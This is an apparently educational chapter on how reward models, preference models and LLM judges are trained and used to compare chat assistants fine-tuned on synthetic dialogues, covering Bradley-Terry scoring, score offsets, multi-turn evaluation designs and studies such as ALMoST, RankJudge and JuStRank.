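# Reward models and preference models as evaluators of assistants trained on synthetic dialogue

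## Reward models, preference models and assistants trained on synthetic dialogue

A chat assistant starts as a base model, a neural network trained to predict the next fragment of ordinary text. Its developers then fine-tune it by training it further on example conversations until it answers a question instead of merely continuing the text. People used to write many of those conversations, but language models now write a large part of them. A synthetic dialogue is a conversation in which a language model wrote the assistant's turns, the user's turns or both.

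Synthetic dialogue is cheap enough to produce that a developer can have several competing datasets and need to find out which one trains the best assistant. Human evaluation is slow and expensive, so developers often use a reward model instead. This is a network trained on human choices or ratings to score the quality of a reply in context with a single number. A reward model trained on choices between pairs of replies is also called a preference model, though some authors use that term for any model that predicts which of two replies people will prefer.

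The generator is the language model that writes the synthetic dialogues, the assistant is the model trained on them, and the evaluator is whatever scores the assistant's replies. In this section's running example, a developer fine-tunes two copies of one base model, copy A on 20,000 dialogues from one generator and copy B on 20,000 dialogues from another, with every other setting the same. Both copies then answer the same few hundred prompts, and a reward model scores the replies. If copy A scores higher, how much the developer can conclude about the two sets of dialogues depends on how the dialogues were produced, what the scores mean, and what "better" means.

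### Ways of making the dialogues

In the simplest recipe, a strong model, called the teacher, answers prompts that developers have collected. The assistant trains on the tasks these prompts cover and picks up the style of the teacher's answers. In *Lecture 2* of a course on reinforcement learning from human feedback, Lambert describes the usual way to expand the data. Developers start from good prompts, often human-written, ask a strong model for modified versions, and have the same model or another one write the answers. This easily yields ten times as much data. During fine-tuning, developers usually mask the user's turns so that the assistant learns to predict only its own side of the dialogue.

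A single model can also write both sides of a dialogue, a method known as self-chat. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, mentions a 2018 forerunner in which two instances of a dialogue agent simulated task-oriented conversations with each other. This gave researchers fully annotated dialogues without a large human-written corpus.

In the remaining route, a separate language model, the user simulator, plays the user and talks to an assistant. *Goal Alignment in LLM-Based User Simulators for Conversational AI* (2025) lists three uses for simulators: producing fine-tuning data, serving as a conversation partner in reinforcement learning, and testing finished assistants. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) notes that most simulators are themselves assistant models instructed to play a user. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative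 LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) describe the turns these simulators write as overly cooperative and well structured, whereas human users rephrase things confusingly, skip steps and get frustrated. They instead fine-tune the simulator on the user turns of WildChat, a large collection of real conversations with chatbots. The assistant then produces its training dialogues jointly with the simulator, in conversations of up to five rounds, rather than learning from a fixed set of transcripts. It learns from a score that it receives at the end of each conversation.

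### From choices to scores

Developers usually build a reward model by adding one linear layer on top of a language model already fine-tuned for chat. The network processes the context and the reply, and the added layer converts the network's internal state at the last token into a single score. The training data record which of two replies to the same prompt an annotator chose. They don't include scores for the replies, so training needs an assumption that links scores to choices.

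The standard assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Write $x$ for the context, $y_1$ and $y_2$ for two replies, and $r(x,y)$ for the score of a reply. Then

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Training adjusts the network so that the choices the annotators made become as probable as possible. For a chosen reply $y_c$ and a rejected reply $y_r$ the loss is

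$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big),$$

averaged over all pairs. This amounts to logistic regression on score differences, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, points out.

Suppose the network gives the chosen reply 2.0 and the rejected one 0.5. The difference is 1.5, so the predicted probability of the annotator's choice is σ(1.5) ≈ 0.82 and the loss is about 0.20. If the annotator had picked the other reply, the predicted probability of that choice would have been about 0.18 and the loss about 1.70, and the next training step would have moved the scores towards the opposite order. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5 and a loss of about 0.69.

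*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) sets out the assumptions under which the Bradley-Terry formula describes annotators. They are that each reply has one fixed true value in its context, that each annotator perceives that value with a personal bias, and that the difference between the biases on two replies follows a logistic distribution with the same spread for every prompt. (A normal distribution gives the closely related Thurstone model.) The fixed true value is probably the hardest assumption to accept for open-ended chat, where people want different things from the same question. Lambert's description of the Bradley-Terry model as "a useful approximation, not a law of nature" seems about right.

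The same formula is also used to rank whole assistants, which is easy to confuse with its use in reward models. In Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between anonymous chatbots, each chatbot is a player with one score. Sun and colleagues cite a ranking of 130 models from more than 1.7 million votes, an average of over 26,000 matches per model. For a reward model, each reply is a player and typically plays only one match. The reward model can score a new reply only by generalising from the text of other replies.

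### Scores without a common zero

Only the difference between two scores for the same context enters the loss. Take any reward function $r$ and add a quantity $f(x)$ that depends on the context but not on the reply, so that $r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + f(x)$. For every pair,

$$r'(x,y_c) - r'(x,y_r) = r(x,y_c) + f(x) - r(x,y_r) - f(x) = r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r).$$

Adding a function $f(x)$ of the prompt alone to the reward changes no predicted probability and no term of the loss. Scores of 12.0 and 10.5 fit the annotator's choice as well as 2.0 and 0.5. Conversely, because σ is strictly increasing, two reward functions that give the same probability for every pair must have the same score differences, so they can differ only by some $f(x)$. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) therefore treats all such functions as one equivalence class.

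A trained network outputs a definite number, so it has some particular $f(x)$. The annotators' choices don't determine this $f(x)$, which depends instead on the network's starting weights and how training happened to go. Its effect on the scores can be large. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, report that their best reward model's scores on a standard benchmark ranged from −33.5 to about 2.7, and that a reply scoring −15 was as likely to be the better of its pair as the worse.

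Copies A and B must therefore answer the same prompts. The offset $f(x)$ then cancels for each prompt and doesn't distort the average score difference or the win rate, which is the share of prompts on which A's reply scores above B's. If A answered coding questions and B answered requests for recipes, the gap between their averages would reflect both quality and the network's different offsets for code and recipes. The same problem is less obvious in longer conversations. The context includes everything said so far, so once A and B have given different first replies, their second replies no longer share a context.

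Reward scores lack a fixed zero point because of the training data, not the architecture. Annotators normally compare replies to the same prompt. Sun and colleagues see no inherent advantage in this restriction and argue for also comparing replies to different prompts, which would determine the offsets between those prompts' scores.

### Ratings and prompted judges

Another way to get a fixed scale is to train on ratings. Annotators grade each reply on its own, and training minimises the squared error between the network's output and the grade. In HelpSteer2, a dataset from NVIDIA, the helpfulness grade runs from 0 to 4. A predicted 3 means "mostly helpful" for any prompt, to the extent that the graders held easy and hard prompts to the same standard.

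Wang and colleagues collected both ratings and pairwise preferences for the same prompts and replies, then trained regression and Bradley–Terry reward models from the same 70-billion-parameter model. On RewardBench, a test in which the evaluator picks the better of two replies, the best regression model scored 93.0% and the best Bradley–Terry model trained from scratch scored 92.7%. A Bradley–Terry model that started from the regression model's weights reached 93.7%. The annotation format made little difference to accuracy in this one dataset, so developers can choose between the formats on other grounds, such as whether they need absolute scores.

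An LLM judge is a general language model instructed to grade a reply or compare two, and it writes its verdict as text instead of using a trained scoring head. It needs no preference data to set up and can give reasons, though writing them may take hundreds of tokens, while a reward model needs about as much computation as a single token. On the same benchmark, the prompted judge GPT-4o scored 86.7%. That figure is from 2024, and general models have improved a great deal since, but Lambert's more recent summary similarly reports that prompted judges tend to do worse than trained reward models on these benchmarks and are widely used anyway. Much of what researchers know about biased automatic evaluation concerns LLM judges, and a bias found in a judge may not be present in a given reward model.

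### Filtering, training and evaluating

Developers use reward models to filter data, train assistants and evaluate finished assistants. They typically filter by best-of-n selection, sampling n replies to a prompt, keeping the one with the highest score and fine-tuning on it. They train with reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring replies more likely, usually with a penalty if the assistant drifts too far from the starting model.

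Filtering and training depend mostly on the order of replies to one prompt, and those replies usually come from one model. Sun and colleagues build on this, arguing that a reward model for optimisation need only preserve the true order, so any increasing transformation of the true reward would suffice. Evaluation, by contrast, compares replies from two models, which differ in systematic ways. One may write longer answers or apologise more. If the evaluator favours such a habit, it errs in the same direction across prompts.

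An evaluator that makes fewer errors can still rank two assistants wrongly if its errors favour one of them. Suppose people would prefer assistant A's reply to assistant B's on 55% of prompts. An evaluator that gets a random 30% of pairs wrong will put A's win rate at 0.55 × 0.7 + 0.45 × 0.3 = 52%. This is too low but still above 50%, so with enough prompts the ranking will be correct. An evaluator that gets only 10% of pairs wrong, but always in B's favour, will put A's win rate at 45%, and more prompts will only make the wrong ranking look more certain.

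Machine translation researchers, who have been evaluating their metrics for about two decades, have separate terms for the two abilities. Gehrmann (2025) explains in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* that segment-level performance means judging individual pairs correctly, system-level performance means ranking whole systems correctly, and a metric that is good at one is not always good at the other. Gehrmann also argues that reward models and evaluation metrics should share methods but cannot replace each other, because a measure that becomes a target ceases to be a good measure (Goodhart's law). For the same reason, a reward model that selected A's training dialogues is a doubtful judge between A and B.

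### Helpful and preferred

An assistant is helpful to the extent that it gets its users closer to what they were trying to do, for example by writing code that runs or giving a true answer they can act on. A reply is preferred, however, when a rater chooses it over another reply, and the rater is often someone who did not write the prompt and has to guess its purpose.

Preference and helpfulness overlap heavily. In Wang and colleagues' data, preference strength correlated at 0.90 with the difference between the two replies' helpfulness grades. Yet when two replies had the same grade, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. Some of these preferences reflect differences too small for a five-point scale to capture. Others result from the guidelines, which told annotators to consider instruction-following first, then correctness, then formatting and clarity, so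 a neater layout can decide between two equally useful answers. A preference also doesn't show how good either reply is, because annotators still choose between two poor replies unless both are so bad that they discard the pair.

Suh and colleagues get somewhat closer to measuring helpfulness by showing their LLM judges the simulated user's goal, which the assistant never sees. The judges can then assess whether the conversation served that goal. Their scores are still a language model's opinion, and only testing with real users can show whether they match the help those users get.

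### ALMoST, an early example

Kim, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Large Language Models through Synthetic Feedback*, built an assistant, ALMoST, almost entirely from simulated material. They first trained a reward model, replacing human choices with the rule of thumb that a larger model with more and better example conversations in its prompt writes the better reply. After filtering, they had about 13,700 comparisons between replies from LLaMA models of different sizes. The reward model agreed with human choices in a separate dataset only 65.2% of the time, compared with 59.4% for always picking the longer reply.

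Next, a 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model wrote both the user and assistant turns, with a different prompt for each role. At each assistant turn it generated four replies, and the reward model selected one. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on about 20,000 of these demonstrations, most of them very short exchanges. They then trained it further by reinforcement learning with the same reward model.

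The researchers used the reward model to filter the data and train the assistant, but not to evaluate it. They evaluated ALMoST with two multiple-choice tests of values and truthfulness, and with 80 open questions on which human workers and GPT-4, as an LLM judge, compared it with other assistants. The workers preferred it to Alpaca, a model trained on answers from OpenAI's InstructGPT, 55% of the time, and to Dolly-v2, trained on human-written examples, a little under 59% of the time. Against Vicuna, trained on conversations that users had shared from ChatGPT, it won 25% of the comparisons and tied 25%. Three workers judged each pair and agreed only moderately. GPT-4's judgments were similar but favored Vicuna more than the workers' did.

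One of their side experiments resembles the case of copies A and B. They fine-tuned the same base model on dialogues made with and without the reward model's selection, and had GPT-4 compare each version with Alpaca. The version with selection won 54.3% of the time and the version without it 40.0%. Changing the prompt for the model that wrote the assistant's replies had a larger effect. With a plainer prompt and no selection, the win rate fell to 15.0%. The better prompt also produced longer replies, so some of that gap may come from GPT-4's bias toward longer replies.

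The workers preferred ALMoST to Alpaca, even though it scored lower on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects. The finished ALMoST scored 28.9%, compared with 40.3% for Alpaca and 31.3% for the base model.

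## Setting up the comparison

The developer wants any difference between the scores of copies A and B to come only from the dialogues. This requires ruling out other causes and deciding what the reward model should score when a conversation has more than one exchange.

### Holding everything else fixed

Both copies start from the same base model checkpoint. Otherwise one copy could win because it was better before training began. The result holds only for that base model, so it's worth repeating the comparison on another before generalising.

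An equal training budget keeps either copy from winning just because it trained on more data, but budgets can be equal in different ways. *ReSURE* (Du, Xiang and colleagues, 2025), a paper on training with unreliable dialogues, lists one synthetic dataset that averages 4.32 turns per dialogue and another that averages 2.48. With 20,000 dialogues from each, one copy would train on about 1.7 times as many replies as the other. The developer should decide in advance whether to match the number of dialogues, which tests which set is better to generate more of, or the amount of assistant text, which tests which text the model learns more from. The learning rate and the number of passes over the data should match too, and the developer should choose the final checkpoints on separate validation prompts, because choosing each copy's best checkpoint by its test score would favour whichever copy's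 scores fluctuated more.

Decoding settings control how a model picks each next token, and a more random setting can make the same model look worse. *SKG-Eval* (2026), a method for grading multi-turn dialogue, uses one temperature (the setting for randomness) for all models where possible and generates the conversations several times. The system prompt and length limit should also be the same. A limit that cuts off the wordier copy mid-sentence would lower its score, even though users might never see that cutoff.

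Training is partly random because the random seed determines things like the order of the examples. More test prompts reduce the uncertainty about these two trained models, but only more training runs can show whether the gap would persist with different seeds. *CollabSciReM* (Gaddipati, Rabby and Auer, 2026) compares ways of training assistants for scientific conversation and reports results over three seeds. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, its method averaged 7.15 on a ten-point test and the rival method averaged 7.02, with standard deviations of 0.20 and 0.19. If scores vary roughly normally and each method is trained once, the rival would score higher about one time in three.

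The test prompts should come from real users. Simulated prompts may resemble the simulated user turns in one of the training sets, which would give that copy an advantage. Simulated users also differ measurably from real ones. In *Controllable User Simulation* (2026), human conversations from WildChat averaged 4.3 turns of 113 words, while a language model prompted with a persona and a goal produced 7.9 turns of 75 words. Collections of real prompts also differ from each other. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) contrasts WildChat, whose users were mostly doing everyday tasks, with LMSYS-Chat-1M, whose users came to Chatbot Arena to test chatbots. The Arena conversations are shorter and contain more edge cases and ill-defined tasks.

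WildChat is so widely used that it is hard to keep out of training. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) trains on 80% of it, and Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues (2026), in *TURNWISE*, generate synthetic conversations from its prompts. Suh and colleagues, whose assistant learns by talking to a simulator, use one fixed partition so that neither the simulator nor the assistant trains on the roughly 18,000 test conversations. The reward model's training data also needs to be checked for test conversations. *WildReward* (2026), for example, trains reward models on real users' interactions with chatbots. A reward model trained on a test prompt may score replies higher simply because they resemble the one it was trained to prefer. The developer can check for this overlap only if the reward model's makers have published its training data.

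### Three ways to score a conversation

In fixed-history scoring, both copies receive the same prewritten earlier turns, and the reward model scores only the next reply. Because the context is identical, the reward model's offset cancels. This method misses differences in how the copies would have handled those earlier turns. If copy B tends to misread opening requests, the scores won't reflect this, because another model has already answered the opening request.

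In own-conversation scoring, each copy talks to a user simulator, the reward model scores every reply in the context of the conversation so far, and the developer averages the scores. The average now reflects clarifying questions, mistakes and repairs, but also the simulator's quirks. Averaging can also hide faults that spread over several turns. A reply that contradicts an earlier one may still score well, even though the earlier one is in the context. *SKG-Eval* reports that LLM judges similarly overrate replies that are coherent locally but inconsistent with the rest of the conversation.

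In whole-dialogue scoring, the reward model receives the finished conversation as one input and returns one number. With a standard reward model and the same formatting, this number equals the last reply's score in own-conversation scoring, because the input in both cases is all the earlier turns followed by that reply. The whole-dialogue score therefore leaves out the scores of the earlier replies.

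Suppose a simulated user with a Mac writes "How do I back up my laptop?" Copy A asks whether the laptop is a Mac or a Windows machine. Copy B assumes Windows and gives full instructions. The user tells each copy that it is a Mac. Copy A then gives the Mac steps, and copy B apologises and gives them too. For fixed-history scoring, the developer uses a prepared history in which the assistant has already asked which kind of laptop it is and the user has answered "a Mac". The scores below are invented.

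| What the reward model scores | Copy A | Copy B | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next reply to the fixed history | 2.0 | 2.3 | B |
| First reply in own conversation | 0.4 | 1.5 | B |
| Second reply in own conversation | 2.0 | 1.7 | A |
| Average over own conversation | 1.2 | 1.6 | B |
| Whole dialogue | 2.0 | 1.7 | A |

Fixed-history scoring favours B because B writes slightly better Mac instructions once someone else has asked the clarifying question. The average also favours B, because a clarifying question contains little information and scores poorly by itself. Whole-dialogue scoring favours A, but only because B's last reply opens with an apology. None of the three methods gives A credit for sparing the user a page of useless instructions.

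### Comparing different histories

The two opening replies in the example share a context, so the comparison of 0.4 with 1.5 is sound. The second replies follow different histories. Write $h^A_t$ for everything that precedes copy A's reply $a^A_t$ at turn $t$, and likewise for B. Over $T$ turns, the gap between the two averages is

$$G = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[r(h^A_t, a^A_t) - r(h^B_t, a^B_t)\Big].$$

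An offset $f(h)$ no longer cancels here. It changes the gap by

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=2}^{T}\Big[f(h^A_t) - f(h^B_t)\Big].$$

The sum starts at the second turn because the opening messages are identical. Suppose another reward model fits the annotators' choices equally well but adds 0.5 to any reply that follows a user's correction. B's second reply then scores 2.2, and B wins the whole-dialogue comparison. If this model subtracts 1.0 instead, B's average falls to 1.1, below A's.

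Changing the history can also reverse the ranking of two replies, which an offset cannot do. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tests Skywork-Reward-V2, a trained reward model, on 291 pairs in which one reply was written with access to stored memories about the user. With the memories in the reward model's input, that reply scored higher in 81.1% of pairs. With the memories removed and the replies unchanged, it scored higher in 19.6%. Human annotators preferred it in 45.0%, so the reward model did not match them well in either condition.

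Training data could help fix the offsets. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *MUSIC* that standard preference datasets consist mostly of single-turn pairs and of longer conversations that differ only in the last turn. They added about 31,000 pairs of simulated conversations that start from a shared opening and then diverge, with one assistant secretly instructed to do worse at every turn. A reward model trained on such pairs has to compare replies that follow different histories. Li and colleagues then used this model to pick replies over three turns, and an LLM judge preferred the resulting conversations to those produced using a reward model trained without the extra pairs. The judge was Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had also written the training pairs, so part of the improvement may be a better match to Gemini's preferences. The reward model could read only 2,048 tokens, and many real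 conversations are longer.

For a developer with an ordinary reward model, the safest main comparison uses fixed conversation histories, ideally from several sources. Letting each copy hold its own conversations is still useful for seeing how it behaves, but a small gap between the copies' average scores in those conversations means little.

### Rating the dialogues instead of the assistant

One shortcut is to score the dialogues themselves with the reward model, without training an assistant on them. Du and colleagues did this for six datasets. Their reward model was built on DeBERTa, a much older and smaller type of network than current reward models use. They joined each multi-turn dialogue into one input and averaged the scores over each dataset. They then combined these averages with GPT-4o's grades to label the datasets as high, normal or low in quality.

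They also fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on each dataset, with a limit of 20,000 samples. GPT-4 graded the resulting assistants on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn questions, and on a longer multi-turn extension. Each dataset's rating can therefore be compared with the grade of the assistant trained on it. The grades below are for ordinary fine-tuning, without the paper's proposed method.

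| Dataset | Source of the dialogues | Average reward of the data | Assistant on MT-Bench | Assistant on the extension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatAlpaca | ChatGPT | 3.00 | 6.97 | 5.99 |
| UltraChat | ChatGPT | 1.92 | 6.68 | 6.22 |
| M2Lingual | ChatGPT | 1.49 | 7.21 | 6.65 |
| OpenAssistant | Human volunteers | 0.28 | 6.20 | 5.48 |
| WildChat | Real users with ChatGPT | 0.17 | 7.14 | 6.74 |
| ShareGPT | Real users with ChatGPT | −0.33 | 6.08 | 5.80 |

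WildChat ranked fifth by reward but produced the second-best assistant on MT-Bench and the best on the extension. The rank correlation between the rewards and the assistants' grades is about 0.37 for MT-Bench and 0.09 for the extension. This is limited evidence, since it comes from six datasets and a single seed. The Llama model had also already been instruction-tuned. It scored 7.13 on MT-Bench and 6.64 on the extension before this training, and most of the datasets made it worse.

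There are good reasons to expect a mismatch between a dataset's average score and the quality of the assistant trained on it. The datasets contain different prompts, which shift their averages by different amounts. The three sets that ChatGPT wrote entirely have the highest averages, perhaps because their simulated users write tidier messages. More fundamentally, the score measures the generator's replies, whereas the assistant's quality depends on what the base model learns from them. Excellent replies add little if the base model could already write them, and may do harm if they are too far beyond its abilities.

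Reward scores did help select dialogues within a dataset. When Du and colleagues dropped the lowest-scoring quarter of the dialogues, the ordinarily fine-tuned assistant's score rose from 6.97 to 7.15 on MT-Bench and from 5.99 to 6.68 on the extension.

A newer reward model also predicted assistants' performance much better across datasets in *Stronger Models are NOT Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning* (2024), which compares data from different teacher models. With a 27-billion-parameter reward model, the rank correlation between the data's reward scores and the trained assistants' performance ranged from 0.75 to 0.94, depending on the base model. Adjusting the scores for how well the data suited the base model raised the lowest correlation to 0.81 and changed the others little. Scoring the data is therefore a reasonable way to discard weak datasets before training.

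It doesn't replace the training run, though, and some researchers go straight to training. Fainman, Kadlecová and colleagues (2026), in *Turnslide*, judge their synthetic tool-use conversations only by how accurate small models become after training on them. *Bilevel Optimization of Synthetic Trajectories for Multi-Turn LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) goes further and weights each synthetic conversation by its effect on the trained model's performance on real validation tasks.

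### What single-turn tests miss

Many evaluations use only single prompts, which avoids the trouble with conversation histories. Graf and colleagues measured what this leaves out by taking questions from AlpacaEval, a single-turn test, and putting up to seven related exchanges before each one. Every question still made sense alone, and GPT-4 had written all the earlier assistant turns, so each model under test received the same history. GPT-4.1 judged the model's last reply against GPT-4's answer to the same question without the history. This gives a win rate, adjusted for reply length, that can be compared with the model's ordinary AlpacaEval score.

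For some models the two scores differed by only about five percentage points. Olmo 3 7B, an open model, fell from 42.2% on the single questions to 36.8% in conversation, and GPT-5 Chat fell from 88.5% to 83.5%. The judge also compared each model's reply in conversation with its reply to the question alone. GPT-5 Chat's reply in conversation won only 40.2% of the time, so even a strong model tended to answer worse after a few turns of related conversation.

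The researchers then continued training an early version of Olmo 3 7B on sets of 10,000 synthetic conversations. In one set, a real user's question followed user turns that a language model had written independently of each other. Another set mixed these conversations with self-chat.

| Training data | Win rate in conversation | Win rate on single questions |
|---|---|---|
| No added conversations | 10.0% | 23.9% |
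| 10,000 stacked conversations | 24.1% | 25.1% |
| 10,000 stacked and self-chat conversations | 20.7% | 25.6% |

On single questions, the added conversations seem to have made almost no difference, and the mixed set is slightly ahead. In conversation, both sets raised the win rate to roughly double or more, and the stacked set leads by 3.4 points. A developer who tested copies A and B on single prompts could miss most of what the model learned from the dialogues, or pick the wrong copy. Training on the stacked set also lowered accuracy on the MMLU knowledge test from 66.7% to 61.4%, a drop that neither win rate measures.

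GPT-4.1 both wrote some of the replies in the training data and judged the results, which may have inflated the gains over the untrained version. The histories also came from a stronger model. When Graf and colleagues used a weaker one, absolute scores changed but the ranking of models typically did not, which is some reassurance about fixed histories in general.

### Can an evaluator find one bad turn?

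Multi-turn tests help only if the evaluator detects what goes wrong in a conversation. *RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this ability with planted flaws. GPT-5.5 generated 1,200 pairs of conversations about machine learning papers, biomedical research and company filings. Both conversations in a pair drew on the same document, and one of them contained a single flaw in one turn. The seven kinds of flaw included contradicting an earlier answer, forgetting an instruction and guessing when the question was ambiguous. Automatic checks removed pairs in which the flaw was missing or was not the only one. The final set of 652 pairs also excluded those on which all judges agreed, those that people had flagged as unclear, and the hardest 5%, where labelling errors were most common.

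Tang and colleagues tested 21 LLM judges and no trained reward models. A judge got credit only if it picked the better conversation, located the flawed turn and named the kind of flaw. They fitted a Bradley–Terry model that treats each judgment as a match between a judge and a conversation pair, and converted the judges' estimated strengths to Elo ratings, where a 400-point difference corresponds to odds of ten to one. The judges' ratings ranged from 762 for gpt-oss-20b to 1959 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

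The hardest flaw to detect was failing to ask for clarification, which is copy B's mistake in the laptop example. Pairs with this flaw had a median difficulty rating of 1525. Under the fitted model, Gemini 3.1 Pro would get full credit on a pair with that rating about 92% of the time, and gpt-oss-20b about 1% of the time. Made-up answers and needless refusals were much easier to detect, with a median rating of 849. An evaluator can therefore catch fabrications well and still almost never notice that an assistant should have asked a question.

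Reward models score one conversation at a time. A smaller experiment in the same paper tested the judges in a similar way, having them grade each conversation in 100 of the pairs separately from 1 to 10. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the sound conversations over four points higher on average than the flawed ones, but for the three weakest judges the difference was less than one point. The ranking of judges also changed somewhat, with a correlation of 0.81 between the two methods. A developer can run the same test on a reward model before relying on it, by planting one flaw in a copy of a good dialogue and checking how far the score drops. If the flaw is in an early turn and the score barely moves, the reward model is effectively grading the last reply.

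### Two recent comparisons

Gaddipati and colleagues' study is close to the controlled design, but it holds the dialogues fixed and varies the reward. GPT-4o mini wrote 8,620 research conversations based on 700 pairs of research questions and methods. GPT-5 mini, as an LLM judge, scored them once for general conversational quality and once with scientific rigour and formatting added. These scores determined which conversations each assistant learned to prefer. The data, base models and training recipe were otherwise the same.

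For the evaluation, a simulator held a four-turn conversation with each assistant about each of 300 papers not used in training. DeepSeek-V4-Pro then compared the whole conversations in pairs, with each pair shown in both orders. The researchers chose this model because it belongs to a different family from the judge that scored the training data. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the assistants trained with the scientific reward for all four base models, with a win rate of 65.3% when reply lengths were matched.

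Results on other tests were less uniform. On MINT, which gives an assistant up to five rounds of interaction to solve a problem, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model solved 47.1% of the problems before this training, 43.4% after training with the general reward and 36.9% after training with the scientific reward, even though the judge preferred this last version in conversation. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model improved slightly with both rewards.

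Suh and colleagues compare assistants trained with different user simulators, and they also ran an experiment with 283 people. They use validation conversations to choose checkpoints and report the average reward on held-out test conversations. Each conversation begins with a real person's message, and the simulator writes the user's later turns. This is a sensible compromise because every assistant gets the same real openings, although the histories diverge after the first reply. As in the work of Gaddipati and colleagues, the rewards come from LLM judges. A developer can replace the judge with a trained reward model and keep the rest of the design, but then has to deal with the offsets.

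## Choosing a reward model that can rank assistants

The developer needs a reward model to score the replies of copies A and B. A reward model can be good at picking the better of two replies, at ranking whole assistants correctly, or at training a good assistant. Published tests mostly measure the choice between two replies, and their makers mostly care about training. Comparing A with B requires ranking assistants, which a reward model may do poorly even if it does the other two jobs well.

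### How errors turn into a wrong ranking

Accuracy on pairs, the share of reply pairs that an evaluator orders as people did, counts all errors alike, even when they all favour one assistant. A general formula covers the earlier example of an evaluator that erred only in B's favour. Let $p$ be the share of prompts on which people prefer A's reply. Let $a$ be the evaluator's error rate on those prompts and $b$ its error rate on the prompts where people prefer B's reply. The evaluator then gives A a win rate of

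$$W = p(1-a) + (1-p)\,b.$$

If $p = \tfrac12 + \delta$, so that $\delta$ is A's true lead over an even split, this becomes

$$W - \tfrac12 = \delta\,(1-a-b) - \tfrac12\,(a-b).$$

Errors of both kinds shrink the measured lead, but this shrinkage alone can't reverse it as long as $a+b$ is below 1. The term $\tfrac12(a-b)$ shifts the result by the same amount however large the true lead is, and is zero when the two error rates are equal. The table compares an evaluator that gets 30% of pairs wrong whichever assistant deserves to win with one that gets 14% wrong where A deserves to win and 6% wrong where B does.

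| People prefer A on | Win rate with 30% even errors | Win rate with 14% and 6% errors |
|---|---|---|
| 75% of prompts | 60.0% | 66.0% |
| 52% of prompts | 50.8% | 47.6% |

The second evaluator is right about 90% of the time and gives the better estimate when A is far ahead. But with these error rates, it picks the wrong winner when A is only slightly ahead, with a true share between 50% and 55%.

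### JuStRank

*JuStRank* (Gera, Boni and colleagues, 2024) was the first large test of how well evaluators rank whole assistants. In it, 48 evaluators scored the replies of 63 chat systems to the 500 prompts of Arena Hard, a set of difficult user requests, producing about 1.5 million scores. Eight evaluators were trained reward models. The other 40 came from prompting each of ten general language models to act as an LLM judge in four ways: giving a number from 0 to 100, choosing a grade from "Very Bad" to "Very Good", answering yes or no to whether the reply was good, and comparing the reply with one by GPT-4.

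The researchers ranked the systems by averaging or otherwise combining each evaluator's scores. They then compared the ranking with one based on about 300,000 human votes on hard English prompts in Chatbot Arena. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, the share of system pairs two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The best reward model, URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B, reached 0.82, which means it ordered about 91% of the pairs as people did. The best LLM judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct choosing among verbal grades, was about nine times as large and reached 0.83.

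LLM judges varied a great deal with the prompt. Mistral Large reached 0.81 when it chose a verbal grade and 0.37 when the researchers used the probabilities of its yes and no answers. A trained reward model spares the developer this choice, but the eight reward models also differed widely among themselves:

| Reward model | Agreement with people (tau) | Decisiveness | System bias |
|---|---|---|---|
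| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 0.82 | 1.84 | 0.085 |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 0.78 | 2.46 | 0.100 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-8B | 0.77 | 1.39 | 0.076 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 0.76 | 1.84 | 0.092 |
| InternLM2-20B | 0.72 | 1.90 | 0.098 |
| InternLM2-7B | 0.71 | 2.35 | 0.113 |
| GRM-Llama3.2-3B | 0.71 | 2.30 | 0.114 |
| Eurus-7B | 0.63 | 2.49 | 0.138 |

(These values of tau come from fitting a Bradley–Terry model to each evaluator's scores. With plain averages, some are slightly higher.)

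Decisiveness is how much an evaluator exaggerates the gap between two systems. Gera and colleagues plotted each evaluator's win rate for a pair of systems against the human win rate and fitted an S-shaped curve with a single parameter. When the parameter is 1, the curve is a straight line and the evaluator neither exaggerates nor understates the gap. At 2, a human win rate of 60% becomes 65% and one of 80% becomes 90%. At 5, which several LLM judges reached, they become 73% and 98%. Some of this exaggeration may arise because voters with different tastes pull the human win rate towards 50%. Either way, a reward model's win rate of 65% for copy A doesn't mean that 65% of people would choose A's replies.

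System bias is the more serious problem for a ranking. For each system, the researchers subtracted the human win rate from the evaluator's, averaged over all opponents, after correcting for decisiveness. The last column of the table gives the standard deviation of these differences across systems. URM-LLaMa's is 0.085, so it typically over- or underrated a system by eight or nine percentage points. Evaluators also shared some biases, which makes agreement between two reward models weaker evidence for a ranking than it seems. Most overrated Athene-70B, often ranking it first, and they gave GPT-4-0613 a median rank of 38, while people ranked it 27th.

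Across all 48 evaluators, those with less bias ranked systems better (a correlation of −0.56), and so did the more decisive ones (0.55). Among the eight reward models in the table, only the relationship with bias seems to hold. Their correlation with tau is about −0.87 for bias and −0.53 for decisiveness. The sample is small, but it shows no sign that a reward model with more extreme win rates is the better choice.

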